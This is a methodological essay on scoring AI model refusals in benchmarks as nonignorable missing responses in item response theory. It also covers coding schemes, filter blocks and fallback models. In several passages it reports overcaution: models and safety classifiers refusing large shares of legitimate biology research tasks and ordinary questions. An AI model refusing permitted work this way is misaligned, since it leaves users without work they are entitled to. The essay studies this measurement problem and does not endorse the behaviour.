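# Modelling AI refusals as nonignorable missing responses in psychometric models

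## Refusals in benchmark data and the ideas needed to model them

Psychometrics is the branch of statistics that estimates abilities and attitudes from people's answers to test questions. Psychometricians have long had to decide how to treat questions that students leave blank. Lord (1974), in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters when there are Omitted Responses*, offered a method for using the information in these omissions. People who test language models now face the same decision when a model refuses some of the questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. If the refusal is related to the answer the model would have given, or to the model's ability, statisticians call the missing answer a nonignorable missing response, and a score that ignores it can be badly wrong.

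On some benchmarks, evaluators want to measure refusals. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, where refusing a harmful request generally counted as the correct response. Refusals are a problem on benchmarks of knowledge and skill because they hide the answer the evaluator wanted. The table below uses invented data for four models and six items. Items 1 to 4 are ordinary chemistry questions, and items 5 and 6 concern toxins.

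| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | correct | wrong | correct | refused | refused |
| B | correct | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | correct |
| C | correct | wrong | wrong | correct | refused | wrong |
| D | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct | wrong |

A's score depends on how the evaluator treats its two refusals. If they are left out, A got three of four answers right (75 percent), ahead of B with four out of six (67 percent). If they count as wrong, A drops to 50 percent, behind B. If A had answered both toxin questions correctly, it would have scored 83 percent and tied with D. Nothing the evaluator has seen shows which of these scores is closest to A's true ability.

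Gaps of this size occur in practice. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 percent when a weaker Anthropic model answered the questions Claude Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the higher score ranked second and the lower one 94th.

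### Estimating ability from a table of answers

A table like the one above is a response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Write X = 1 in a cell if the model answered correctly and X = 0 if it answered wrongly. A second matrix of the same shape, R, records whether there is an answer at all: R = 1 if the model answered and R = 0 if it did not. (Some papers code it the other way round, among them Guo and Xu (2019), in *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items*, so it pays to check.)

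Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, b. The simplest member bears the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(X = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For a model with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73.

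Every item in the Rasch model separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) drops that restriction and gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability:

P(X = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With the same ability and difficulty as before, the probability of a correct answer is 0.88 for an item with a = 2 and 0.62 for an item with a = 0.5. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability to account for answers that a model gets right by luck. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions to benchmark data.

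The choice between these formulas depends on the data. In the safety data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch restriction on all eight. But extra parameters are hard to estimate reliably with few test-takers, and a benchmark study has perhaps a couple of hundred, whereas human tests tend to have thousands. When they split their AI models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each, the 25 items of one benchmark (AdvBench) that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28 percent of that discrimination in the other. Priors, which pull extreme estimates back towards typical values, raised the figure to 68 percent.

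IRT has an obvious attraction for anyone with holes in the data: it does not need a full row. To estimate θ, the fitting procedure looks for the value that makes the observed answers most probable, and it multiplies together only the cells that hold an answer:

L(θ) = product, over the items with R = 1, of P(X = 1) where the answer was correct and 1 − P(X = 1) where it was wrong

For model A this product has four factors, since items 5 and 6 are left out. The formula includes the item difficulties, so A's estimate is still on the same scale as B's, even though B answered six items. This only works if there is enough overlap. The experiments in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) required at least two observed items per system and at least three systems per item. The same paper warns that some patterns of missing data can still bias the estimates. Statisticians worked out in general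 terms which patterns do this fifty years ago.

### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) introduced the standard classification of missing-data mechanisms. A missing-data mechanism is the process that determines each cell's probability of being empty, and the classification sorts mechanisms by what that probability depends on.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the probability that an answer is missing does not depend on any of the answers, observed or unobserved, so that P(R | X) = P(R). Refusals would be MCAR if a company tested a stricter filter on a random fifth of requests and the filter blocked all of them, regardless of their content.

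Answers are, confusingly, called missing at random (MAR) when the chance that an answer is missing may depend on data the evaluator has recorded but, given those data, does not depend on the missing answers themselves: P(R | X) = P(R | observed X). For example, a filter might block some questions because they mention toxins, and block them equally often whether or not the model knows the answer. The evaluator can see each question's topic and so can include it in the analysis.

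Responses are missing not at random (MNAR) when the probability that a response is missing depends on the unseen answer, even after accounting for all the observed data. For example, a model produces MNAR data if it refuses the toxin questions it would have got wrong and answers the others.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. A model can correctly answer 40 of 50 chemistry questions and 20 of 50 biology questions, so its true score is 60 percent. It refuses 20 of the 100 questions.

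| Which 20 questions the model refuses | Correct among answered | Answered-only score | Score with both topics weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 20, at random (MCAR) | 48 of 80 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 biology questions, at random within biology (MAR) | 52 of 80 | 65% | 60% |
| 20 biology questions that it would have got wrong (MNAR) | 60 of 80 | 75% | 73% |

The answered-only score, the share of answered items that the model got right, is accurate only when refusals are completely random. Refusals that depend on topic inflate it, and weighting by topic corrects this. IRT makes a similar correction through the item difficulties, since it predicts lower accuracy on hard items than on easy ones. In the last row, no reweighting of the observed answers recovers the true 60 percent.

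Missingness is ignorable when an analyst can leave the mechanism out of the model without biasing the estimate of ability. Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, give the usual two conditions for test data. The responses must be missing at random, and the parameters that govern which responses are missing must be distinct from those that govern the answers, so that knowing one set gives no information about the other. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017), in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*, describe these conditions as sufficient, so an analysis may still be valid when they don't hold. The conditions apply to inference from a likelihood, like the product above. A plain average requires stronger conditions, as the 65 percent in the table shows.

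Refusals can also be nonignorable even when they don't depend on the particular answer withheld. For example, if the most able models have the strictest filters, a high refusal rate is evidence of high ability, and an analysis that discards refusals loses that evidence. Guo and Xu model this possibility with a separate trait for leaving items blank, and they attribute nonignorability to the correlation between that trait and ability.

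Researchers have not agreed on which kind of missing data real refusals are. In their simulations, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, group safety refusals with network delays and exceeded rate limits as missing completely at random, because such failures are external to the model. Yet they also simulate items that trigger safety mechanisms by deleting every wrong answer to those items, which makes missingness depend on whether the answer was wrong. Their argument for randomness is weak because a filter can be wholly outside the model and still select by subject. LatchBio, which ran Claude Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at biology tasks in September 2026, reported that the model almost always refused work on pathogens and never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

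That finding rules out MCAR for those tasks, but the refusals could still be MAR or MNAR. These two mechanisms differ only in how missingness relates to the unseen answers, so analysts often cannot tell from the data which one they have (Dai, 2025, in the lecture *Missing Data in IRT & Psychometrics*). Refusals that depend on topic carry a further risk, even if they are MAR in the ordinary sense, because models differ systematically in which items favour them (*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026). If model A is unusually good at toxin biology, its chemistry answers understate how well it would have done on items 5 and 6, and neither the Rasch model nor the 2PL has a term for this interaction.

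### Omitted and not-reached items

Testing organisations distinguish omitted items from not-reached items. An omitted item is one that the student skipped before answering a later one. Not-reached items are the unbroken run of blanks at the end of the test, where the student presumably ran out of time. The two plausibly have different causes, so Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, examined separately whether time limits and omissions were ignorable.

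The scoring rules also differ, and the differences vary between programmes. Dai describes the rules of three large ones. PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, scores omitted items as wrong and excludes not-reached items. It also treats items that malfunctioned during the test as not reached. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, also scores omitted items as wrong, but it excludes not-reached items when estimating item difficulty and counts them as wrong when estimating students' proficiency. NAEP, the American national assessment, gives an omitted multiple-choice item partial credit equal to the chance of guessing correctly, which is a quarter of a point for an item with four options.

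A refusal resembles an omission in that the model receives the question, returns something other than an answer, and goes on to answer the next one. The causes of refusals are uncertain, as are those of omissions. Among the studies that Dai reviews, one found that weaker students omit more, and another suggested that able students may be more likely to leave a question blank when they do not know the answer. Bacci and Bartolucci's standard example of nonignorable omission is a test that penalises wrong answers more than blanks, where the choice to skip depends on ability. Refusals can be much more common than omissions, however. In the 2018 PISA reading test, students omitted between about 3.6 and 7.4 percent of items, depending on the part of the test, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered 7 tasks out of 100 on one of LatchBio's benchmarks.

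An exhausted budget is the counterpart of a not-reached item. Evaluators commonly cap the time a model may spend on a task or the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it may produce, and a model that hits the cap stops without a final answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, still scores such runs, nearly always as incorrect according to its documentation. PISA, by contrast, does not score not-reached items.

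The likeness is closest when a model has to answer a long series of items in one go. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five language models filled in questionnaires about how students manage their own learning, and left between 14 percent (GPT) and 35 percent (LLaMa) of the data missing. The paper attributes the gaps to memory or token limits and classes them as missing completely at random (MCAR), because an item's position in the questionnaire did not affect the response to it. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, but it would not hold for a benchmark where hard problems take more tokens than easy ones, because the token limit would mainly remove the answers most likely to be wrong.

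### Where the comparison with students breaks down

An evaluator can ask a model the same question again without it remembering the first attempt, which psychometricians can almost never do with students. The model's response may change between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often the same prompt flipped between refusal and compliance across repeated runs. At temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the output, 5 to 12 percent of prompts flipped, depending on the model. At temperature 1, 12 to 24 percent did. Some of these flips came from the automated judge that labelled the responses, not from the models. Even so, when a matrix has one run per cell, whether a cell contains a refusal depends partly on chance, and repeating the prompt will sometimes produce the missing answer.

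The other difference is who refuses. A student chooses to skip a question, so psychometricians can treat omissions as signs of a personal trait. For Claude Fable 5, a classifier (a separate program that sorts requests into allowed and disallowed) screened each prompt, and a flagged prompt never reached the model. The resulting blank reflects the company's policy and the classifier's errors, and the company can retune the classifier at any time. Refusals also depend on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. On one LatchBio benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time with one harness and 16.8 percent with another. A "willingness to answer" estimated from such data therefore describes the whole system, including the harness and any classifier, rather than the model alone.

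### Three treatments of a refused cell

An evaluator can score a refusal as zero. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, does this for refusals and all other non-answers, so that all models have the same denominator and none can raise its accuracy by abstaining on hard items.

The evaluator can instead leave the cell empty and estimate from the remaining responses. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with two-option questions, takes this approach and checks its results by filling each gap with the item's most common response.

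The evaluator can instead treat each refusal as an observation in its own right, analysing the matrix R together with X to estimate willingness to answer alongside ability. Rose, von Davier and Xu (2010), in *Modeling Nonignorable Missing Data With Item Response Theory (IRT)*, compared models of this type with the two simpler rules on simulated data and on the answers of about 250,000 students in 30 countries. Model A in the opening table scores 50 percent if its refusals are counted as zeros and 75 percent if they are left as empty cells. The joint analysis can't produce a score for it until there are enough models and items to estimate how willingness and ability are related.

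## Recording what kind of non-answer occurred

The matrix R holds only ones and zeros, and a zero can stand for different events. A filter may have stopped the request, the model may have refused because of the topic, or the reply may have run out of tokens halfway through a calculation. An evaluator who saves only the zero can't tell later which of these happened. Each non-answer (any response that gives no scorable answer) therefore needs a code for its cause before any scoring.

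### A coding scheme

The examples in this table are invented.

| Code | Decision rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider block | A filter outside the model stopped the request or the reply before the model had done any work | The reply is empty and the log gives "refusal" as the reason it ended |
| Policy refusal | The model's own text declines because of what the question asks for, and gives no scorable answer | "I can't help with questions about toxin production" |
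| Abstention | The model states that it does not know, is not sure or lacks information, and commits to no answer | "The image is too blurred for me to identify the species" |
| Partial or hedged answer | The reply has some of the requested content, along with a caveat, a refusal phrase or a deliberate omission | "I'd rather not go into this, but the answer is C" |
| Refusal partway through a task | A block or policy refusal that comes after the model has run a command or written part of an analysis | The model loads a data file, plots it and then declines to interpret it |
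| Unparseable or truncated output | The reply hit a token or time limit, or the scoring program found no answer in it, and the text neither declines nor admits ignorance | A calculation that stops in the middle of a line |

The coder should check the log first, because a block may leave no text to read. The coder should then look for a scorable answer and judge the wording last. This order matters most for hedged answers. A reply that apologises and then picks option C has answered the question, so it gets the usual mark and a flag for the hedge. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scheme for replies about images. Its "attempted answer" label includes replies that also contain refusal language, and a separate indicator marks the mixture. On open-ended tasks, the marker grades any content by the usual rubric and keeps the flag.

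The coding scheme also needs a rule for clarifying questions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classes them as ambiguous, neither refusal nor compliance. Coding them as abstentions for lack of information seems reasonable on a benchmark where nobody will reply to the model. For refusals partway through a task, the coder should also record whether the filter or the model ended the run.

### Telling a provider block from a policy refusal

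A block by a provider's filter and a refusal by the model itself look alike to a user, but researchers can often tell them apart from the logs. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times each on 107 biology tasks. They searched every log for traces of a provider's filter. OpenAI's and xAI's filters each return a recognisable phrase, and Anthropic's interface sets the stop_reason field to "refusal". The researchers then used a judge model to find refusals by the tested model itself in the remaining runs.

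For Anthropic's models, the stop reason may not be enough to distinguish a classifier block from the model's own refusal. Anthropic explains in a guide to Claude Fable 5 that both carry the stop reason "refusal", and that a second field, stop_details.category, identifies the classifier that fired. A sample record from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, has empty content, the category "cyber" and a single output token. If the older Claude models in the study behaved the same way, the rule used by Wintermute and colleagues counted some policy refusals as provider blocks.

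Blocks are also easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block arrives as a normal response rather than an error, so a script that checks only for errors passes an empty string to the scorer, which marks it wrong. A block can also cut off a reply partway through. In one of Anthropic's examples, the text stops after one word with no explanation. Without the stop reason, a coder would take that for truncated output.

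Because the filter acts first, it hides part of the model's own behaviour. On legitimate research tasks, the filter blocked GPT-5.5 in 40 percent of runs, and the model itself declined in another 4 percent. The model could decline only in the 60 percent of runs that got past the filter, so its own refusal rate was 4 out of 60, or about 7 percent. That rate covers only the tasks the filter let through, which are presumably the milder ones. By contrast, LatchBio found that nearly all refusals from xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model itself, whichever harness it used.

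### Why one code for everything misleads

Suppose a strong model and a weak model each leave 20 of 100 questions unanswered. The strong model refuses 15 on policy grounds and runs out of tokens on 5, while the weak model refuses 5 and runs out of tokens on 15. An evaluator who records all non-answers under one code sees the same rate for both models and concludes that missing answers are unrelated to ability. With separate codes, the evaluator can see that policy refusals rise with ability and truncations fall. The numbers are invented, but there is evidence that different kinds of non-answer can depend on ability in different ways.

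Unparseable output can be a direct symptom of low ability. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted two of the sixteen layers of a small Llama model. The model's mathematics score fell to 7 percent of its former value, and when asked for JSON, it produced parseable output for only 10 percent of prompts.

A policy refusal can require skill. In LatchBio's tests of Grok 4.6, two tasks disguised a viral genome by splitting its sequence into fragments, and the model detected the virus in both. A weaker model might have missed the virus and done the tasks.

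By contrast, a model that abstains because it does not know the answer would probably often have got it wrong. Abstentions also depend on the prompt. In experiments by Suresh and colleagues, telling models to refuse when an image held too little evidence raised refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points.

When a filter screens only the incoming prompt, the responses it blocks may be missing at random once the analyst accounts for topic and wording. Wintermute and colleagues found that configurations that refused more legitimate tasks also refused more disguised hazards (a correlation of 0.91), and attributed this to the surface text of the prompts. This case is the most convenient for an analyst, but the same reasoning doesn't extend to blocks that come later in a run.

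### Topic, harness and timing in LatchBio's runs

The largest set of runs on a single recent model comes from the company LatchBio, which published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks the day the model was released, without margins of error. Across the 10,552 runs, the model refused every long task and nearly every task on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks.

Refusals depended on the type of work as well as on the organism. The model refused some requests to interpret human genomes, such as assessing how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. It did not refuse to count genetic differences against a reference sequence, and it seldom refused to write data-processing code. An evaluator who wants to adjust for the cause of refusals should therefore label each item by both its subject and the type of work it asks for.

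Of the two harnesses compared earlier, Pi had a refusal rate of 49.3 percent and Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, had a rate of 16.8 percent. Pi produced more refusals on every benchmark LatchBio tried. With Claude Opus 5, however, Claude Code had produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An evaluator therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from another model's results.

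LatchBio doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is how a harness handles a block in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's instructions require the developer to remove or rewrite the refused turn before continuing, and a harness that leaves it in place might trigger the filter again.

On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost instantly, which LatchBio takes as a sign that a classifier blocked the incoming prompt. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis. The median for these runs was about 1,900 output tokens and four executed commands before stopping. Forty percent of these runs had opened a .h5ad file, a format for gene-expression data. LatchBio suggests that the model had looked at the raw data before stopping.

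Refusals partway through a task may depend partly on what the model has done so far. A thorough model opens more files and writes more detailed biology than a careless one, so its work contains more that could trigger a filter. These refusals could therefore be related to ability even where a block at the start of the task would not be, so they need their own code.

### Partial answers in an audit of 18 models

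*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) audited 18 frontier models and one less advanced control model on 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts came in sets of three that differed only in the biological risk of the target protein, and each model received each prompt five times. For most of the models, three judge models placed each reply on a five-level scale (compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal, non-responsive) and gave it one of 16 reason codes. The codes include safety policy, biosecurity concern, uncertainty and claimed inability to do the task, so they can separate a policy refusal from an abstention.

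Partial compliance made up 15.8 percent of all replies. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the highest-risk prompts but answered at least 10 percent of them only in part. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17 percent of these prompts and partly answered 64 percent. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 3 percent and fully answered 93 percent. A binary label of refused or not refused puts both models in the low-refusal group. On a capability benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would lose marks for what it left out, and the evaluator could not tell whether it had withheld that content or been unable to produce it.

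The refusal rate can also depend on which codes count as refusals. Weidener and colleagues define "strict refusal" in three ways in the same paper: direct refusals plus non-responsive replies, direct plus indirect refusals, and all three together. The choice changes the rate by little more than a percentage point over the whole audit, but for GPT-5.4 Mini on the highest-risk prompts, the three definitions give 31, 42 and 46 percent.

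The audit had no separate code for provider blocks. Its protocol automatically gave the reason "safety policy" to any reply that came back marked as filtered, without showing it to a judge. Of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent carried that reason. Weidener and colleagues read this as a sign of a few standard refusal templates, but the coding rule may have produced some of the uniformity.

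### How judges err

Evaluators with thousands of replies to classify usually use another language model as the judge, and these judges are good at identifying refusals. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies, with a kappa of 0.857. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The judge in *Blind Refusal* (2026) reached kappas of 0.891 and 0.933 against two reviewers when it sorted replies into help, deflection and hard refusal. Its kappas were between 0.50 and 0.59 on finer judgements about engagement and harm.

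High overall agreement between annotators can hide poor agreement on partial refusals. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two human annotators agreed on 95.8 percent of replies overall but on only 48.6 percent of partial refusals. Most of the replies in the sample were outright refusals, which are easy to classify. If people can't agree on partial refusals, their labels aren't a firm standard for checking a judge.

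Judges tend to label these doubtful cases as refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators disagreed on about 11 percent of replies, typically ones that asked for clarification or gave some help after admitting a limitation. WildGuard, the automatic classifier, labelled them refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested its judges on 89 deliberately hard cases, and they agreed with a human on 81. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it compliance.

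Phrase matching errs in the opposite direction, by missing refusals. Dhoka and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain one of 27 stock phrases. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models to refuse by giving only reasons. Asked how to blow up a house, one of these models replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, without using a stock phrase. When Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase matcher with their judges on 150 prompts, the two disagreed on four, all hedged refusals that the matcher had missed.

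A small error rate can badly distort a low refusal rate. Let p be the true refusal rate, m the share of refusals that the judge misses, and f the share of answers that it wrongly calls refusals. Then:

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose the judge miscodes 10 percent of refusals and 10 percent of other replies, and a model refuses 50 of 1,000 questions. The judge correctly codes 45 of the refusals but also codes 95 other replies as refusals, so the observed refusal rate is 14 percent when the true rate is 5 percent. The table gives the result for other true rates.

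| True refusal rate | Observed rate | Share of flagged replies that are real refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 97% |

An evaluator who knows m and f can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

For the first row this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5 percent. The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't identify which cells are wrong, so the response matrix still has 95 real answers marked as missing. If hedged answers are more likely to be incorrect, and the judge is more likely to mistake them for refusals, the coding makes missingness depend on whether the answer is correct. The data would then be MNAR because of the judge's errors, not the model's behaviour.

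The judge's error rates also differ between tested models. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three judges on 97.2 percent of replies from one Llama model and on 85.7 percent of replies from OLMo 7B. If these shortfalls are treated as error rates of 3 and 14 percent in both directions, two models that each truly refuse 20 percent of questions would appear to refuse 22 and 28 percent. The evaluator should therefore hand-code a random sample of replies from each tested model and estimate m and f separately, rather than rely on a single validation figure for the judge.

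Someone should also read a sample of the judge's output before trusting it. In a supplementary run by Weidener and colleagues, one judge labelled 58.1 percent of replies non-responsive. They checked those replies and found that they contained long technical answers.

### Repeated runs and what to log

A model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, so each cell needs several runs. Wintermute and colleagues used three and Weidener and colleagues used five, but neither number is enough to catch rare refusals. If a model refuses a prompt 20 percent of the time, the chance of seeing no refusals is 51 percent with three runs and 33 percent with five. Saving every run as its own row is best, because a majority label discards the occasional answer to a question the model usually refuses, and those answers are valuable for estimating the responses missing because of refusals.

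Running the judge twice on the same text also helps separate changes in the model from changes in the judge. *The Instability of Safety* counted 81 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 appeared to switch between refusing and complying at temperature 0, but the judge alone caused at least nine of these apparent switches.

For each run, the log should contain:

- the full text of the reply, the stop reason and any category that comes with it
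- the number of tokens and commands before the run ended
- the model version, the harness and its version, and the exact system prompt
- the model that wrote the final answer
- the language of the prompt
- the date and time

The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question) can greatly affect how often a model refuses. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's two models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three, mostly because of one prompt that told the model to refuse when in doubt.

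The log should include the name of the model that answered, because some services can use a fallback, a second model that answers when a filter blocks the first. Anthropic's interface can do this automatically and marks the replies that come from the fallback. If the evaluator doesn't save that mark, the score mixes results from two models. The higher of Vals AI's two scores for Claude Fable 5 did this by design.

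Language had a smaller effect in *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages that counted only explicit refusals with no useful content. Of 400 open-ended questions per language, GPT-4o refused eight (2 percent) in Zulu and none in English.

The date matters because providers change their filters without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its refusal benchmark changed from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that providers were modifying their safeguards. Evaluators comparing models should test them all within a few days of each other, and rerun a fixed set of prompts at the end to check whether the filters have changed.

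## Scoring a refusal as wrong, as missing or by a substitute answer

An evaluator who does not want to fit a statistical model can count refusals as wrong, leave them out, or replace them with a second AI model's answers. These methods measure different things, so their scores for the same AI model can differ by tens of points.

Let a be the share of items that the tested model answered and c its accuracy on those items. Let q be the fallback's accuracy on the items that the tested model refused.

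| Treatment | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as wrong | a × c | The share of all items on which the user gets a correct answer from this model |
| Answered-only | c | How often the model is right when it answers |
| Fallback | a × c + (1 − a) × q | The accuracy of a system made of two models |

An evaluator interested in ability usually wants a different quantity, full-set accuracy, which is the share of all items that the model would get right if it answered every one. It equals a × c + (1 − a) × u, where u is the model's own accuracy on the items it refused. The evaluator can't observe u, so anyone who reads one of the three scores as full-set accuracy is assuming a value for u. Counting refusals as wrong assumes that u is zero, leaving them out assumes that u equals c, and using a fallback assumes that u equals the substitute's accuracy on the refused items.

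Model A in the opening table answered four of six items and got three right. If a fallback model answered the two toxin questions for A, A's score would depend on the fallback, even though A's ability would be the same. With B or D as its fallback, A would score 67 percent, because each gets one of the two questions right. With C, it would stay at 50 percent, because C refuses one question and gets the other wrong.

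### Reasons for counting refusals as wrong or dropping them

*JMed48k*, the Japanese medical benchmark, counts refusals as wrong partly to keep a shared denominator and partly because a licensing exam tests whether the candidate gives correct answers, which a model that refuses has not done. The second reason is a good argument if the score is meant to measure delivered answers, but a weaker one if it is meant to measure medical knowledge, especially since the same rule counts server errors and timeouts as wrong.

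*PentestEval* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It tests models on penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. If a model clearly does not attempt a task, the evaluators rerun the task and do not count the refusal as a failure of capability. They found six refusals in 648 runs (0.93 percent), all in the two stages where the model has to write or revise an attack program. With so few refusals, the choice of scoring rule can change the overall score for those stages by less than a point.

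A benchmark can count refusals as failures and still let readers separate them from other failures by reporting the refusal rate alongside the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model passes 40 percent of runs and refuses 20 percent, a reader can work out that it passed half of the runs it did not refuse. The result still depends on the test software, which here ends a run at the first refusal it detects, even if the agent might have continued after an initial objection.

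Dropping refusals can distort a comparison when the models refuse at different rates. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version. They removed refusals, including safety refusals and "I don't know" answers, from most of their tests, but counted them as correct on a disinformation test. On the medical questions, the original Llama-70B refused 633 of 14,000 prompts (4.5 percent) and the warm version refused 50 (0.4 percent), so the two accuracies are calculated on slightly different sets of prompts.

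If the original model would have answered all 633 refused questions wrongly, dropping them raised its score by up to 4.5 points. Warm models' error rate on the medical questions was 8.6 points higher on average across the five models. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but they could account for a noticeable part of it for Llama-70B. Dropping refusals can also favour the warm model. On a trivia test, the warm version of Mistral-Small refused 147 times and the original 14 times.

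Some evaluators compare two models only on the items that both answered. Tessl, a software company, compared Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 on 917 shared scenarios, and Fable 5 led by 92.9 points to 92.0. The company had excluded 26 scenarios, fewer than 3 percent of the total, that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If those 26 count as zeros for Fable 5, its average over all 943 scenarios falls to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead if it averaged more than about 32 points on the 26, which seems likely because it averaged 92 on the rest.

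### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Evaluators had to choose publicly among these ways of scoring refusals when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model often refused API requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI had Opus 4.8 handle the refused requests. The fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, among them GPQA Diamond, where the score was 93.18 percent with the fallback and 55.56 percent without it.

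These two scores also give a rough range for how often the model refused, provided that they come from the same runs. The difference, 37.6 points, is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that many. The system got 6.8 percent of the questions wrong. The refusal rate was therefore between 37.6 percent, if Fable 5 made all of these errors, and 44.4 percent, if Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5's answered-only score was 89 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

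Fable 5's answered-only score was therefore between 89 and 100 percent. That is an excellent result, but the questions it answered presumably include much less biology and chemistry than the full benchmark. The answered-only score also does not show that Fable 5 left around two questions in five unanswered. A reader who saw only the 55.56 percent, however, might take it for a weak science model.

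An average over many benchmarks can hide the effect of how refusals are scored. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another evaluation company, published only blended scores, in which answers from Opus 4.8 count towards Fable 5's result. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8 percent of the tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Fable 5 scored 53 percent, with Opus 4.8 answering 9 percent of the questions.

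The blended score leaves more uncertainty about Fable 5's accuracy than the 9 percent fallback rate suggests, because it doesn't show how many of the fallback questions Opus 4.8 got right. If Opus 4.8 got them all right, Fable 5 itself correctly answered only 44 percent of the test. If Opus 4.8 got none right, Fable 5 correctly answered 53 percent and might have solved the other 9 percent too. Its accuracy on the full set could therefore be anywhere from 44 to 62 percent.

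A blended score also brings the tested model's result closer to its fallback's. Fable 5 scored more than 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, but Opus 4.8 answered the diverted questions in both cases. Apart from chance differences between runs, the whole lead comes from the other 91 percent of questions, where it is closer to 8 points. The effect is greater in areas where the filter diverts most requests. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers send them to Opus 4.8.

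This need not be a flaw for someone choosing a product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report what a developer can count on in practice, and that a score taken without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use. What a developer can count on, however, depends on whether they have turned on the fallback. A score taken with the classifiers on also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do.

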